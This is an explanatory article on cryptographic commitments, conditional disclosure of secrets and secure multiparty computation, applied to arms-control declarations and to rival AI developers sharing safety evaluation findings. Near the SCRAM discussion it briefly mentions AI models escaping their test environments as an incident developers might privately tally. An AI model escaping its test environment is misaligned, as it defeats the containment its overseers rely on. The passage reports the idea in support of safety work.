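The problem is much more acute with North Korea. The United States wants a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites, which would also serve as a target list if the talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that North Korean diplomats arrive with a single hash of 256 or 512 bits on a piece of paper. The hash would be the root of a Merkle tree covering the whole country.

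A grid covers the map from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude. That makes 420 × 360 = 151,200 points, a little over a mile apart from north to south and a little under a mile from east to west. Each point has its own leaf in the tree. The point's two grid coordinates, written as nine-digit binary numbers and joined, give the path from the root to that leaf, with one left or right turn for each of the 18 digits. Opening one location therefore takes 18 extra hashes, or 576 bytes with a 256-bit hash function.

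North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the leaves would hold a sealed statement that nothing is there. Every place on the grid has exactly one leaf, so North Korea can open that leaf to prove whether it declared a site there. With an ordinary list, a government can prove that a site is included, but it can't prove that one is missing without opening the whole list.

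The record for each declared site also has nested layers. The outer layer contains the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, plus the hash of an inner layer. The inner layer lists the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium, and North Korea could keep it sealed until just before an inspection. The outer layer also includes two random numbers. North Korea picks one to prevent others from guessing the sealed contents, and the inspectors supply the other, which proves that North Korea sealed the record after receiving their number.

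North Korea would first freeze production and agree not to move anything between sites. It could then open sites one by one as the talks progressed, perhaps starting with those the United States already knew about. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would gain more confidence if it picked the sites at random.

If American intelligence suspected a hidden site, the United States could name the coordinates and North Korea would have to open the matching leaf. If the leaf listed the site, both sides would plan a later inspection, and if it didn't, a special inspection would follow immediately. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start.

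The argument depends on the special inspection, because if North Korea could refuse one, it could falsely answer "nothing here" at little risk. Each challenge also reveals what the United States suspects, and North Korea's answer confirms or denies it. With unlimited challenges, the United States could check its whole list of suspected sites and learn much of the map that the escrow was meant to protect. An agreement would probably have to limit the number of challenges.

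### Passports for warheads

The North Korean design assumes that nothing moves, but warheads in the United States and Russia move regularly for maintenance, storage and dismantling. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) built a prototype that gives each warhead a sealed "passport" and adds an entry whenever something happens to it.

Each entry records details such as the time, location, status, components, operation and personnel. The software seals every field separately, builds a small Merkle tree from the fields and sends the root to the other country. One field contains the root of the warhead's previous entry, so the entries form a chain, and nobody can alter an old entry without breaking every later link. While this field is sealed, the other country can't tell which entries belong to the same warhead or how many warheads there are.

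Each entry comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it follows the treaty's rules, given the entry before it. Perry and Zhukov describe a Russian warhead that has to travel by rail from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-on-Amur in 72 to 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train for a day, Russia can't prove that it followed the rule, so it opens a field that declares an exception and explains the delay. The United States then either accepts the explanation or refers it to a joint commission.

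At agreed intervals, each country can also pick some of the other's entries and ask to see particular fields. It can infer more from these fields than they contain. If Russia learns that an entry records maintenance in Texas and sees which entry came before it, it can use the treaty rules to work out where the warhead was at that earlier point too.

Neither country would trust a hash function chosen by the other, so the prototype uses one from each and joins the results:

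H(x) = SHA-256(x) ‖ GOST(x),

where GOST is a Russian standard and ‖ means that one string follows the other. A cheat who wanted to change a record would have to find a single substitute that defeated both functions. Joining them in this way doesn't help with secrecy, however. If someone learned to work backwards from either function, the record would be exposed. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate combinations that keep both properties as long as one function is sound.

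| Step in the prototype | Average result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the data for a proof | about 4 minutes 25 seconds |
| Producing the proof | about 33 minutes |
| Size of the proof | 384 bytes |
| Checking the proof | about 23 milliseconds |

These times come from a cloud computer with 64 GB of memory. Perry and Zhukov calculate that a treaty with 10,000 updates a day would need 22.3 GB of storage over 30 years. Producing that many proofs would take about 260 such computers running continuously, which a nuclear power could easily provide. Much of the computation comes from using the official hash functions. One function designed for zero-knowledge proofs needs about 200 times fewer calculation steps than SHA-256 for a comparable task, but it is neither country's national standard.

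The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where the design originated, demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The prototype uses invented warhead records and rules, which the team based on unclassified documents and conversations with retired officials who had worked with both countries' inventory systems. The cryptography runs at a practical speed, but neither government has tried it on its real inventory.

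### What became of the treaties

No treaty is known to have used sealed declarations. Perry and Zhukov describe earlier work on cryptographic commitments in arms control only as proposals. The treaties that involved data exchanges used readable data, and the United States and Russia made that data public under two of the older ones.

Attempts to go further failed long before they reached technical questions such as the choice of hash function. The National Research Council recounts that in 1995 the United States gave Russia a draft agreement for a confidential exchange of warhead totals and production histories, which Russia declined to discuss. According to the American chair of the joint working group, some Russian members gave the impression that the draft covered far more than they were ready to consider. Sealing the data might have made the proposal easier to accept, but Russia would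 still have had to agree to open some of it eventually.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, provided for 18 inspections a year and data exchanges twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* In early 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and missile telemetry, and the United States did the same in response, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In late September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that the two countries had no nuclear arms control treaty in effect and had not begun talks on a replacement.

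Sealed declarations would not have prevented this, because Russia could still decline to open any more of them. The United States would still hold every hash it had received before 2023, and Russia could not rewrite the records behind those hashes.

### An evaluation log opened in turns

Anthropic already runs a sealed ledger, although not for exchange with a rival. It published hashes with the Claude Mythos Preview announcement in April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) promised to release the documents behind those hashes no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw to the affected party. Anthropic started a public ledger in May and had listed 7,349 entries on it by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

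At first, the public sees only a hash and a date for each entry. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the people who maintain the software, the ledger also shows how severe it is. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and normally publishes the full document, so anyone can recompute the hash. The list of hashed fields in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) doesn't include a random number. Leaving it out is probably safe for a detailed description of an unknown flaw, but would be a serious mistake for an entry containing little more than a test score.

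Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash, so an outsider can be sure only that the document existed by the time the hash was published. Two rivals could avoid this ambiguity by sending each other every hash as they created it and including a fresh random number from the other side.

Developers A and B could adapt the North Korean grid to their evaluation logs. If they agree on 16 tests for dangerous capabilities over 64 weeks, the grid has 1,024 leaves, one for each test in each week, and ten hashes are enough to open any of them. A leaf contains either a result or the words "not run", so B can ask whether A tested for bioweapons help in week 30 and get an answer that A committed to beforehand. Each result has three layers: the fact that the test took place, the score, and the full report with the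 elicitation methods.

The developers exchange roots and then take turns. A opens the outer layer of one entry, and B checks it and opens the matching entry in its own log. They continue this way to the scores and eventually the reports. A can't lower its score after seeing B's. If B quits, A has lost only what it revealed in the latest turn. That could still be a lot if the turn involved a full report, so they should leave the most valuable layers until late.

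Leaving them until late also creates a problem, because the mathematics doesn't force either side to open its entries. If there are ten rounds and B opens second, B has no reason to open anything in round ten, because A has nothing left to withhold. A can foresee this and stop after round nine, which removes B's reason to open in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Continuing the exchange indefinitely, with new entries every week, would help, since each side would always have something to lose by stopping. If the two sides are companies, a contract would also help.

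The same is true of Anthropic's ledger. The security company VulnCheck called it a "meaningful first step" but wrote that the real test would come when 168 findings reached their 90-day deadline. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing it. The hash stays on the page, marked as withdrawn, so readers can see that an entry existed but not what it contained.

A's log could also be false. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Unlike the inspectors in the warhead example, B has no physical object to check the log against, so it would need some independent way to repeat or check the test.

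Commitments also can't apply the rule that both scores must be at least 60. If the sealed scores are 72 and 41, somebody has to open one to find out that the condition isn't met. If A goes first, B learns that A's model scored 72, and A receives no report in return.

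## Secrets that open only when a condition is met

With conditional disclosure of secrets (CDS), neither developer has to make this awkward first move. Each sends one scrambled message to a recipient, who can recover the secret from the two messages only if the condition holds.

*Protecting Data Privacy in Private Information Retrieval Schemes* (Gertner, Ishai and colleagues, 1999) introduced CDS for a different purpose: letting a customer buy one entry from a database without the seller learning which entry it was or the customer learning anything about the others. Several servers held copies of the database, and a dishonest customer could extract extra entries by sending them inconsistent queries. The servers did not communicate, so they couldn't compare queries, but CDS let them disguise their answers so that the customer could read them only if the queries were consistent.

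With two parties, A holds x and the secret s, B holds y, and the recipient knows both inputs but not the random string ρ that A and B share. Gertner and colleagues require two things of the parties' messages, m_A and m_B:

- **Correctness:** if f(x, y) = 1, the recipient can calculate s from x, y, m_A and m_B, whatever s and ρ are.
- **Secrecy:** if f(x, y) = 0, then for any two possible secrets s₀ and s₁, the pair (m_A, m_B) has exactly the same probability distribution whether the secret is s₀ or s₁.

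Secrecy in this sense doesn't depend on the recipient's computing power, because the messages contain no information about s. Girish and colleagues allow small errors, with both limits set at 0.09 by default, which would be far too loose for a report on biological weapons. But *Conditional disclosure of secrets with quantum resources* (Asadi, Kuroiwa and colleagues, 2024) describes a known way to reduce both errors to roughly 2⁻ᵏ by using k times the communication and randomness.

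### Matching two hazard codes

Suppose A and B agree on a public list of 101 hazards, numbered from 0 to 100. They want a safety institute to be able to read A's report only if both have found the same hazard. A's hazard is number x and B's is number y. The institute already has an encrypted copy of the report, and the secret s is the key that decrypts it.

All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. A and B share two random numbers, r and t, and send the institute these messages:

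A sends s + rx + t

B sends ry + t

The institute subtracts the second from the first and gets s + r(x − y). If the codes match, x − y is zero, so the result is s.

Suppose the key is s = 42, with r = 13 and t = 60, and both developers have found hazard 7. A computes 42 + (13 × 7) + 60 = 193 and sends the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 92. B computes (13 × 7) + 60 = 151 and sends the remainder, 50. The institute subtracts B's number from A's and gets 42, the key. If B has found hazard 8 instead, it computes (13 × 8) + 60 = 164 and sends 63, so the institute gets 92 − 63 = 29, which is not the key.

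The institute can't recover 42 from 29 without knowing r. If the secret had been 50, then r = 21 and t = 97 would have produced the same two messages, 92 and 63. Each of the 101 possible secrets has exactly one pair of random numbers that fits, so the messages give no reason to prefer any of them. Gertner and colleagues use the same argument to prove secrecy for any number of parties whose inputs must add up to zero.

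A and B need new random numbers every time. If they reused r and t for a second secret and their codes had not changed, the institute could subtract one result from the other and learn the difference between the two secrets.

The definition gives the recipient both inputs, but this protocol works without them. It also keeps the codes hidden, because t makes B's message look random. An institute that didn't know the codes would need a way to tell that 42 is a real key and 29 is not. Laur and Lipmaa, in *A New Protocol for Conditional Disclosure of Secrets and Its Applications*, suggest starting every secret with a fixed number of zero bits. With 40 zero bits, a wrong result would pass as a real key about once in a trillion attempts. Keys used in practice are much longer than two digits, so the developers would replace 101 with a very large prime number.

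The recipient must not know r and t, so it cannot be B. If B saw A's message, 92, it could subtract t to get 32, which equals s + 13x. If B knew that A's code was 7, it could then subtract 91 and recover 42, whatever B's own code was. If B didn't know A's code, it could try all 101 and see which resulting key opened the report, so the condition would not protect the report in either case.

This form therefore suits release to a safety institute, as long as neither developer gives it the random numbers. Two companies in the same country could probably find such an institute. Two hostile states would have more trouble, since each would suspect the institute of working with the other.

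### Releasing the secret to the rival itself

In *Priced Oblivious Transfer* (2001), Aiello, Ishai and Reingold adapted conditional disclosure of secrets (CDS) to two parties so that a shop could sell digital goods without learning what its customers bought. Their method uses homomorphic encryption, which lets someone do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without being able to read them.

B encrypts its code y with a key that only B can open, and sends the result to A. A chooses a random r, which it keeps to itself, and uses the encrypted code to calculate an encryption of

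s + r(x − y).

A sends this back, and B decrypts it. With the numbers above, B gets 42 if its code is 7 and 29 if its code is 8. A never sees B's code or learns whether B obtained the secret. Laur and Lipmaa call this a "disclose-if-equal" protocol. A's secret is safe even if B has unlimited computing power, but B's code is only as safe as the encryption.

The protocol is secure when the encryption scheme's modulus is prime, but many convenient schemes, such as the widely used Paillier system, have a modulus that is the product of two large primes. Suppose the modulus is 77, or 7 × 11, and A's code is still 7. A dishonest B encrypts 18, which is 7 + 11. With r = 13, B gets back 42 − 143 = −101, which leaves 53 modulo 77. The codes don't match, but 53 has the same remainder as the secret, 42, when divided by 11. This would be true for any r, so B has narrowed the secret from 77 possibilities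 to seven.

B wouldn't need this trick if it could guess that A's code was 7. The trick is more useful when A offers several secrets under different codes, because B can choose one number that extracts part of one secret and part of another. Laur and Lipmaa prevent this by adding a random multiple of a power of two to the secret before encrypting it. This padding hides the partial information that a cheating B would get, but an honest B can remove it. The padding takes up space, but a reply under a 1,024-bit Paillier modulus can still carry 433 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. The longer moduli in use today leave more room.

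Laur and Lipmaa also assume that A follows the protocol. They argue that service providers are few enough to audit and have reputations to protect. But a rival developer has a motive to cheat and may refuse an audit. If A replaced s with random digits, B would see the same thing as when the codes differ, so it couldn't tell fraud from a mismatch. B can also cheat, by guessing the code for a hazard it has never found.

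Each run releases a secret in only one direction. If A and B want to exchange reports, they have to run the protocol twice, and whoever receives a key first can refuse to go on.

### The cost of more complicated conditions

The rule that both models must score at least 60 takes as little work to enforce as matching codes, because each developer can check its own score. If A's score is high enough, A sends s + t to the institute, and otherwise it sends a random number. B sends t or a random number in the same way. The institute subtracts and gets s only if both scores qualify. *Conditional Disclosure of Secrets* (Li and Sun, 2020) mentions a similar commercial use, in which two firms show a third party their business plan only if both want to collaborate.

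Gertner and colleagues extend this to any condition built from ANDs and ORs. They split the secret at each AND into random pieces that add up to it, one for each branch, and give every branch of an OR a full copy. The parties send only the pieces whose tests their inputs pass, so the recipient can rebuild the secret only if the whole condition holds. The work required grows in proportion to the number of tests in the formula.

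Comparing two private scores takes more work. Suppose A will share its findings only with a developer whose model scored higher than A's. Scores up to 100 fit into seven binary digits. B's score is higher if, at the first digit where the two scores differ, B has a 1 and A has a 0. If A scored 72 (1001000) and B scored 78 (1001110), the scores first differ at the fifth digit, where B has the 1.

In Laur and Lipmaa's method, B encrypts each of the seven digits of its score separately. A sends back seven locked copies of the secret in random order, one for each place where the scores might first differ. B can open at most one. The random order keeps B from learning which digit decided the comparison, which would have told it more about A's score.

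| Release condition | What the parties send |
|---|---|
| Hazard codes match (release to an institute) | One number each |
| Both scores are at least 60 (release to an institute) | One number each |
| B's score is higher than A's (release to B) | 14 encrypted numbers in total |
| An AND/OR formula with S tests (release to an institute) | At most S + 1 bits for each bit of the secret |
| Any condition on two n-bit inputs (release to an institute) | At most 2^O(√(n log n)) bits for a one-bit secret |

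The last row comes from *Conditional Disclosure of Secrets via Non-Linear Reconstruction* (Liu, Vaikuntanathan and Wee, 2017). It covers even the worst conditions, including ones that follow no pattern and have no compact description. For 256-bit inputs, the formula gives about 2⁴⁵ bits, ignoring the unspecified constant in the exponent. That is far less than 2¹²⁸, the square root of the number of possible inputs, which Liu and colleagues set out to beat, but it would still take several terabytes to release a single bit.

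Nobody knows whether the hardest conditions need this much. Researchers can prove that some conditions need communication proportional to n if the protocol may make no errors. If small errors are allowed, the lower bounds Girish and colleagues can calculate for specific conditions grow only with the logarithm of n, and they explain that stronger bounds would require breakthroughs in a neighbouring field. *New lower bounds for CDS and $f$-routing* shows that checking whether two n-bit codes match requires on the order of log n shared random bits, however long the messages are, and that this is enough if a small leak is acceptable.

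Li and Sun also show that, for long secrets, when each party's input could make the condition fail, each must send at least as many bits as the secret contains. Releasing a secret when two codes match can be done with this minimum. For the simplest condition that cannot, the best linear scheme needs five bits from each party for every four bits of secret. Developers can largely avoid this overhead by encrypting the report normally and using CDS only for the key, as Laur and Lipmaa suggest for long replies.

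These theoretical gaps would matter little to two AI developers. If scores run from 0 to 100, A could handle any rule by running disclose-if-equal once for each score it would accept from B, at most 101 times. For larger inputs, Laur and Lipmaa show that the encrypted version can handle any condition that a computer can check efficiently, with work proportional to the number of logical steps in the check. With a 2,048-bit Paillier modulus, a reply covering a thousand elementary tests would be about half a megabyte. Free-text reports are the exception, because they are hard to reduce to such tests.

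### Locking a finding in advance

CDS needs both developers to take part. With witness encryption, which Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters introduced in 2013, A could encrypt a finding, publish it and take no further part. A encrypts the finding to a mathematical statement, such as "this puzzle has a solution", and anyone who has the solution, called a witness, can decrypt it. A doesn't need to know the solution, or even whether one exists.

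For example, A could lock its report to the statement "there is a valid signature from the safety institute on a certificate that B's model scored at least 60". B would open the report with the signed certificate. However, the basic definition wouldn't guarantee the report's secrecy, because it applies only if no witness exists, and a string that would pass as the institute's signature always exists mathematically, even if the institute has never signed anything. A would need a stronger form called extractable witness encryption, in which anyone able to decrypt the message must in effect know a witness. Cryptographers have found reasons to doubt that this is possible in full generality.

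General witness encryption is still theoretical, but a more limited form has been in public use since 2023. The drand network, run by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy, publishes a signature on a new round number every few seconds. Anyone can encrypt a message to a future round, and that round's signature unlocks it. This method can only enforce the condition that a certain time has arrived. It would still fix one weakness of sealed declarations, because A's entry could be opened on the agreed date even if A refused to cooperate. However, if enough members of the network colluded, they could open the entry early.

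In attribute-based encryption, which Sahai and Waters proposed in 2005, the condition depends on who the recipient is. An authority gives each user a key that reflects the user's attributes, and a sender encrypts a message under a rule about those attributes, such as "government evaluator AND cleared for biology". The technique is closely related to CDS, and Asadi and colleagues list it among the applications of CDS.

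A safety institute could test B's model and, if it scored at least 60, issue B a key with that attribute. A could then encrypt its report so that only keys with that attribute open it. The advantage over plain CDS is that the score comes from the tester, so B can't make it up. However, the institute can make a key for any attributes, so it can read every report, and rivals who trusted it that much could give it their reports directly.

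Attribute-based encryption works at scale. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that speeds up and protects websites, reported in 2023 that it had deployed such a system across more than 400 data centres. Customers use it to decide which locations may use the keys that secure their websites. But Cloudflare runs both the authority and the data centres, so nobody has to trust a competitor.

### Callisto and reports that wait for a match

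The closest everyday example of conditional disclosure is in the reporting of sexual assault. Victims often hesitate to be the first to accuse someone, although they would come forward if they knew others had the same complaint. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed "information escrows" for situations like this. A person deposits an allegation with an intermediary, who forwards it only if a set number of other people make a matching one.

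In 2015 Callisto, an American non-profit, launched a reporting system on university campuses that let a student write an account of an assault and choose to release it only if another student named the same person. In 2018 Callisto and a group of cryptographers published a new design in which Callisto's own servers cannot read reports still waiting for a match.

That design uses secret sharing. The identity of the accused person determines a straight line, and each report adds one point on it. One point reveals nothing about where the line crosses the vertical axis, but two points determine the crossing, which gives the key. For example, suppose the line is 42 + 13u modulo 101, where u is a number specific to each user. A user with u = 5 deposits 6, and a user with u = 9 deposits 58. The value rises by 52 over four steps, so the slope is 13, and the line crosses the axis at 6 − 5 × 13 = −59,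 which is 42 modulo 101.

An outsider who could compute the line for any name could test names one by one. Callisto's design prevents this by requiring help from separate key servers, which process the name without seeing it and can limit the number of attempts.

When two reports match, the key goes to a lawyer, called an options counsellor, rather than to either user. The lawyer contacts each user separately and explains what they could do next. Someone who files a false report to find out whether a certain person has been accused therefore learns much less than if the system sent them the other report.

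AI developers are also reluctant to go first, and an escrow would suit them better than the CDS protocols above in one respect, because A's finding could wait for months until B, or any other developer, filed the same hazard code. Two people who report the same attacker usually both hope for a match, and neither gains from the other's misfortune, but a developer might file a code only to get a competitor's research. Sending matched findings to an institute would reduce that temptation, though the institute would then have to decide how much to tell each developer.

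## Joint computation on private findings

Two rivals who want to swap reports directly using conditional disclosure of secrets must run the protocol twice, once in each direction. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) can check the release condition and release both reports in a single calculation. It can also produce other results, such as a total or a list of the hazards both developers have found.

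Developers A and B would first encrypt their reports and send each other the encrypted files. Neither can read the other's file without its 128-bit key, so the calculation needs only the scores, a and b, and the keys, k_A and k_B. If both scores are at least 60, A receives k_B and B receives k_A. Otherwise, both receive a string of zeros.

### From the rule to a circuit

MPC software first rewrites the rule as a circuit, a fixed sequence of simple operations on bits. Most circuits use XOR gates, which give 1 if their two inputs differ, and AND gates, which give 1 if both inputs are 1.

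Each developer can check its own score, so A enters a bit u, which is 1 if a ≥ 60, and B enters a similar bit v. One AND gate decides whether to release the reports:

f = u AND v

Another 256 AND gates combine f with each bit of the two keys, which leaves the keys unchanged if f is 1 and replaces them with zeros if f is 0. The whole rule therefore takes 257 AND gates. The computers evaluate every gate whatever the inputs are, because skipping one would reveal information about the inputs.

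They also have to do this without seeing the bits. One method is secret sharing, in which each party splits its input into random-looking pieces. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) gives an example in which three servers add 25 and 33, with all arithmetic modulo 100.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first input | 57 | 13 | 55 | 25 |
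| Shares of the second input | 44 | 30 | 59 | 33 |
| Each server's sum | 1 | 43 | 14 | 58 |

The owner of the first input, 25, splits it into three shares, one for each server, by picking 57 and 13 at random and then choosing 55 so that the shares add up to 25 modulo 100. Any two of these shares together reveal nothing about the input. Each server adds the two shares it holds, one from each input, and sends only the sum to the person who wants the answer.

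Addition is easy because each server can do it alone. Multiplication is harder, and in 1991 the cryptographer Donald Beaver found a way to do it with random numbers prepared in advance. For single bits, multiplication is the same as AND. A and B start with shares of three bits, x, y and z, where x and y are random and z = xy. Neither developer knows any of the three. Together they reveal

d = u ⊕ x and e = v ⊕ y,

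where ⊕ means XOR. This gives nothing away, because x and y are random. Each developer then uses d, e and its own shares to calculate its share of

uv = z ⊕ dy ⊕ ex ⊕ de.

If u and v are both 1, and the random bits are x = 1, y = 0 and z = 0, then d = 0 and e = 1. The formula gives 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, which is right.

Every AND gate uses up a fresh set of random bits and requires another exchange of messages. The 256 gates that handle the keys don't depend on one another, so A and B can send the messages for all of them together. At the end, A and B each hold a share of both results. A sends B its share of B's result, B sends A its share of A's, and each adds the two shares of its own result to get a key or a row of zeros.

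The other main method, garbled circuits, goes back to Andrew Yao's work in the 1980s. A prepares an encrypted version of the whole circuit, and B works through it. For every wire in the circuit, A picks two long random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For every AND gate, A makes a four-row table, with one row for each combination of inputs. Each row contains the correct output label, encrypted with the two matching input labels. A then shuffles the rows.

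A sends B the tables and the labels for A's own inputs. B gets the labels for its inputs through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which A offers two labels and B receives one without A learning which. B can then unlock exactly one row in each table, which gives it a label for the next gate. B continues to the last gate without learning what the intermediate labels stand for.

Garbled circuits need only a few rounds of messages however large the circuit is, so they suit parties that are far apart. The basic version protects only against parties that follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should. If A cheats, it could garble a different circuit, such as one that releases B's key whatever the scores are. Stronger versions catch this but need more computation and communication.

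### Finding the hazards that both have seen

A and B may want to know only which hazards they have both found, so that they can discuss those without revealing the rest. Private set intersection is a form of MPC that does this. Each party enters a list, and they learn which entries appear on both.

Suppose a public catalogue gives three hazards the numbers 4, 9 and 13. A has found 4 and 9, and B has found 9 and 13. A picks the secret exponent 3, and B picks 5. All arithmetic is modulo 23. A raises its numbers to the power 3 and sends the results to B, who raises them to the power 5 and sends them back. They do the same with B's numbers, but B goes first.

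| Hazard | Found by | After the first exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 18 | 3 |
| 9 | A | 16 | 6 |
| 9 | B | 8 | 6 |
| 13 | B | 4 | 18 |

The order of the exponents makes no difference, so hazard 9 ends up as 6 on both lists, and the developers know they share it. A also sees that B has one other hazard, which ended up as 18. With numbers of realistic size, A could not practically work out which hazard that was.

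Google uses a protocol of this kind to count how many people who saw an advertisement later bought the product, without swapping customer lists with the advertiser. The fastest protocols can compare lists of millions of items in a few seconds, so processing a catalogue of 101 hazards would be trivial.

A short catalogue also makes cheating easy. B could enter all 101 hazards and learn everything A has found. The developers could limit each list to, say, five entries, or reveal only the number of matches. Neither fix would stop B from guessing, since MPC accepts whatever the parties enter.

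### Farmers, security chiefs and satellite operators

The first large practical use of MPC was an auction of sugar-beet contracts in Denmark on 14 January 2008. Farmers held contracts to supply beets to Danisco, the country's only processor, and cuts in EU support had made it urgent to move the contracts to the farms where growing beets paid best. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* that farmers didn't want Danisco to see their bids, because the company could use them in later contract negotiations. Danisco couldn't leave the auction entirely to the farmers, partly because some contracts served as security for debts that farmers owed the company.

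Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that built the system ran the calculation together using MPC, so none of them had to hold the data. They had considered paying a consultancy to act as a go-between, but this would have been expensive, and they would still have had to agree on who could see the data and who was liable for leaks.

Each of the 1,229 bidders could state how much they wanted to buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The three servers, all ordinary laptops, added up supply and demand using secret shares of the bids. They then repeatedly halved the price range to find where supply met demand, which took about 12 secure comparisons. About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. Talviste (2015), in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*, says the calculation took about 30 minutes, most of it spent decrypting the bids. Bogetoft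 and colleagues timed only test runs with random bids, not the auction itself.

The auction is good evidence that parties with conflicting interests will use MPC, and they ran it again afterwards, but it is weaker evidence about hostile parties. The system kept the three parties from seeing private data but did not protect against sabotage, because none of them seriously suspected the others of trying to break it.

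A later case shows how the separation between servers can fail. In 2011 an Estonian association of technology companies used MPC to compare its members' profits, labour costs and other figures. Three member companies hosted the servers, but they were short of resources, so one person administered all three. According to Talviste, that person could have reconstructed the original data. The association ran the system twice and then switched to a more open method because its board no longer saw a need for the extra privacy.

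The closest precedent for sharing AI safety findings this way is SCRAM, an MIT system for pooling data about cyberattacks. Companies rarely share details of their security failures, which are embarrassing and might help competitors. In 2020 the MIT team collected encrypted data on about 50 incidents from a handful of large companies. *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, from MIT News, counts seven companies, with an average of 50,000 employees, while the later *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, counts six. The system added up the losses from each type of failure, and every company then had to use its own secret key to help decrypt the totals.

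Three types of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, allowing communication over unauthorised ports, and managing security logs badly. Every company said it already blocked unauthorised ports, so they probably wouldn't have discovered the port failures by comparing policies.

The first version of SCRAM was fairly crude. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), a paper on a different system for sharing threat data, accepts that SCRAM showed such calculations were feasible. But it says that people had to type in data at computers cut off from any network, that SCRAM could only count and add, and that one company submitted wrongly formatted data.

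A later run covered 25 American firms with combined annual revenue of more than $23 billion. They reported how well they had implemented 22 security measures, how many incidents had cost them more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023, and which measures had failed. Reynolds and colleagues could see only sums, so they couldn't do the usual check for mistakes in individual entries. Even so, Magrefty, in *Advancing SCRAM*, used the sums to infer sensitive information about individual firms.

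AI developers could copy this design almost directly. Six developers, for example, could learn how many of them had seen a model escape its test environment, or which safeguards had failed most often, without identifying any developer.

Satellite operators have a problem more like the one between rival states. In 2009 an American and a Russian satellite collided and produced more than 2,000 trackable fragments. Operators could predict collisions better if they pooled precise orbital data, but *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu et al., 2016) reports that operators treat their satellites' trajectories as private and refuse to share them. The RAND Corporation proposed MPC as a solution in 2014. The paper's protocol takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, although it has to estimate a complicated triple integral very precisely.

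The European Space Agency is funding a newer system, ShareSat. *Decade of Advancement* (Valdma and Veskus, 2025) describes it as building on a prototype published in 2015. Operators would learn which two objects were involved, when they would be closest and how likely they were to collide, but not each other's full trajectories. Varkel improved the way ShareSat estimates a satellite's position between measurements. The average error was about 15 kilometres with the simplest method and 3 centimetres with a method that uses six measurements. Varkel tested this on real trajectories from the agency, but ShareSat is still in development and rival operators do not rely on it.

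### Why scores are cheap and language models are not

In a modern garbled circuit, an AND gate takes about 32 bytes and an XOR gate takes none. The A-and-B rule, with its 257 AND gates, therefore needs about 8 kilobytes, plus a little more for the oblivious transfers. Finding which of two private scores is higher takes seven AND gates, or 224 bytes.

The developers might also want the circuit to check that each score matches an earlier commitment. Calculating one SHA-256 hash takes about 22,600 AND gates, so checking two commitments would add about 1.4 megabytes, which is still less than a typical photograph.

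The parties spend most of the computation time waiting for messages. The comparison method that Bogetoft and colleagues used in 2008 needs fewer than ten rounds of messages for 32-bit numbers. If each round takes a tenth of a second, the comparison takes less than a second.

Running an AI model inside MPC is slow. Microsoft's *EzPC* describes a test in which one group supplied a model for detecting lung disease in X-rays and another supplied 500 patient images. Neither saw the other's data. The model had only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, but each image took 15 minutes, about 3,000 times longer than normal. The full test took five days and cost less than $100. Two AI developers could accept that time and expense to test a small model on secret questions.

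Language models are much larger. In 2023, PUMA took about five minutes to produce a single token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, which is consistent with the overheads Duddu and He cite. At that speed, a 500-token comparison of two safety reports would take nearly 42 hours, and the best current models are far larger than LLaMA-7B.

A model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token, while comparing two scores takes seven AND gates. MPC can handle many of the multiplications in large batches. But between batches the model calculates exponentials, divisions and comparisons, which MPC has to build from many small steps separated by messages between the parties. The model also has to finish one token before it can start the next.

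For most purposes, developers can run the tests on their own machines and enter only the scores into the joint computation. If they need a language model to read both reports, a secure enclave would be much faster.

### Who gets the answer first

In the last step of the A-and-B protocol, each developer sends the other its share of a key. If B sends first, A can combine its two shares, read B's report and disconnect before B receives anything. A fair exchange would prevent this, but in 1986 Richard Cleve proved that fair exchange between two parties isn't always possible.

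Cleve's proof concerns a simpler task, tossing a coin over a network. Suppose A and B each send one message per round for r rounds. If B goes silent, A still has to announce a result, because otherwise B could cancel any toss it was about to lose. So after every message, each party has a fallback result that it would announce if the other went silent.

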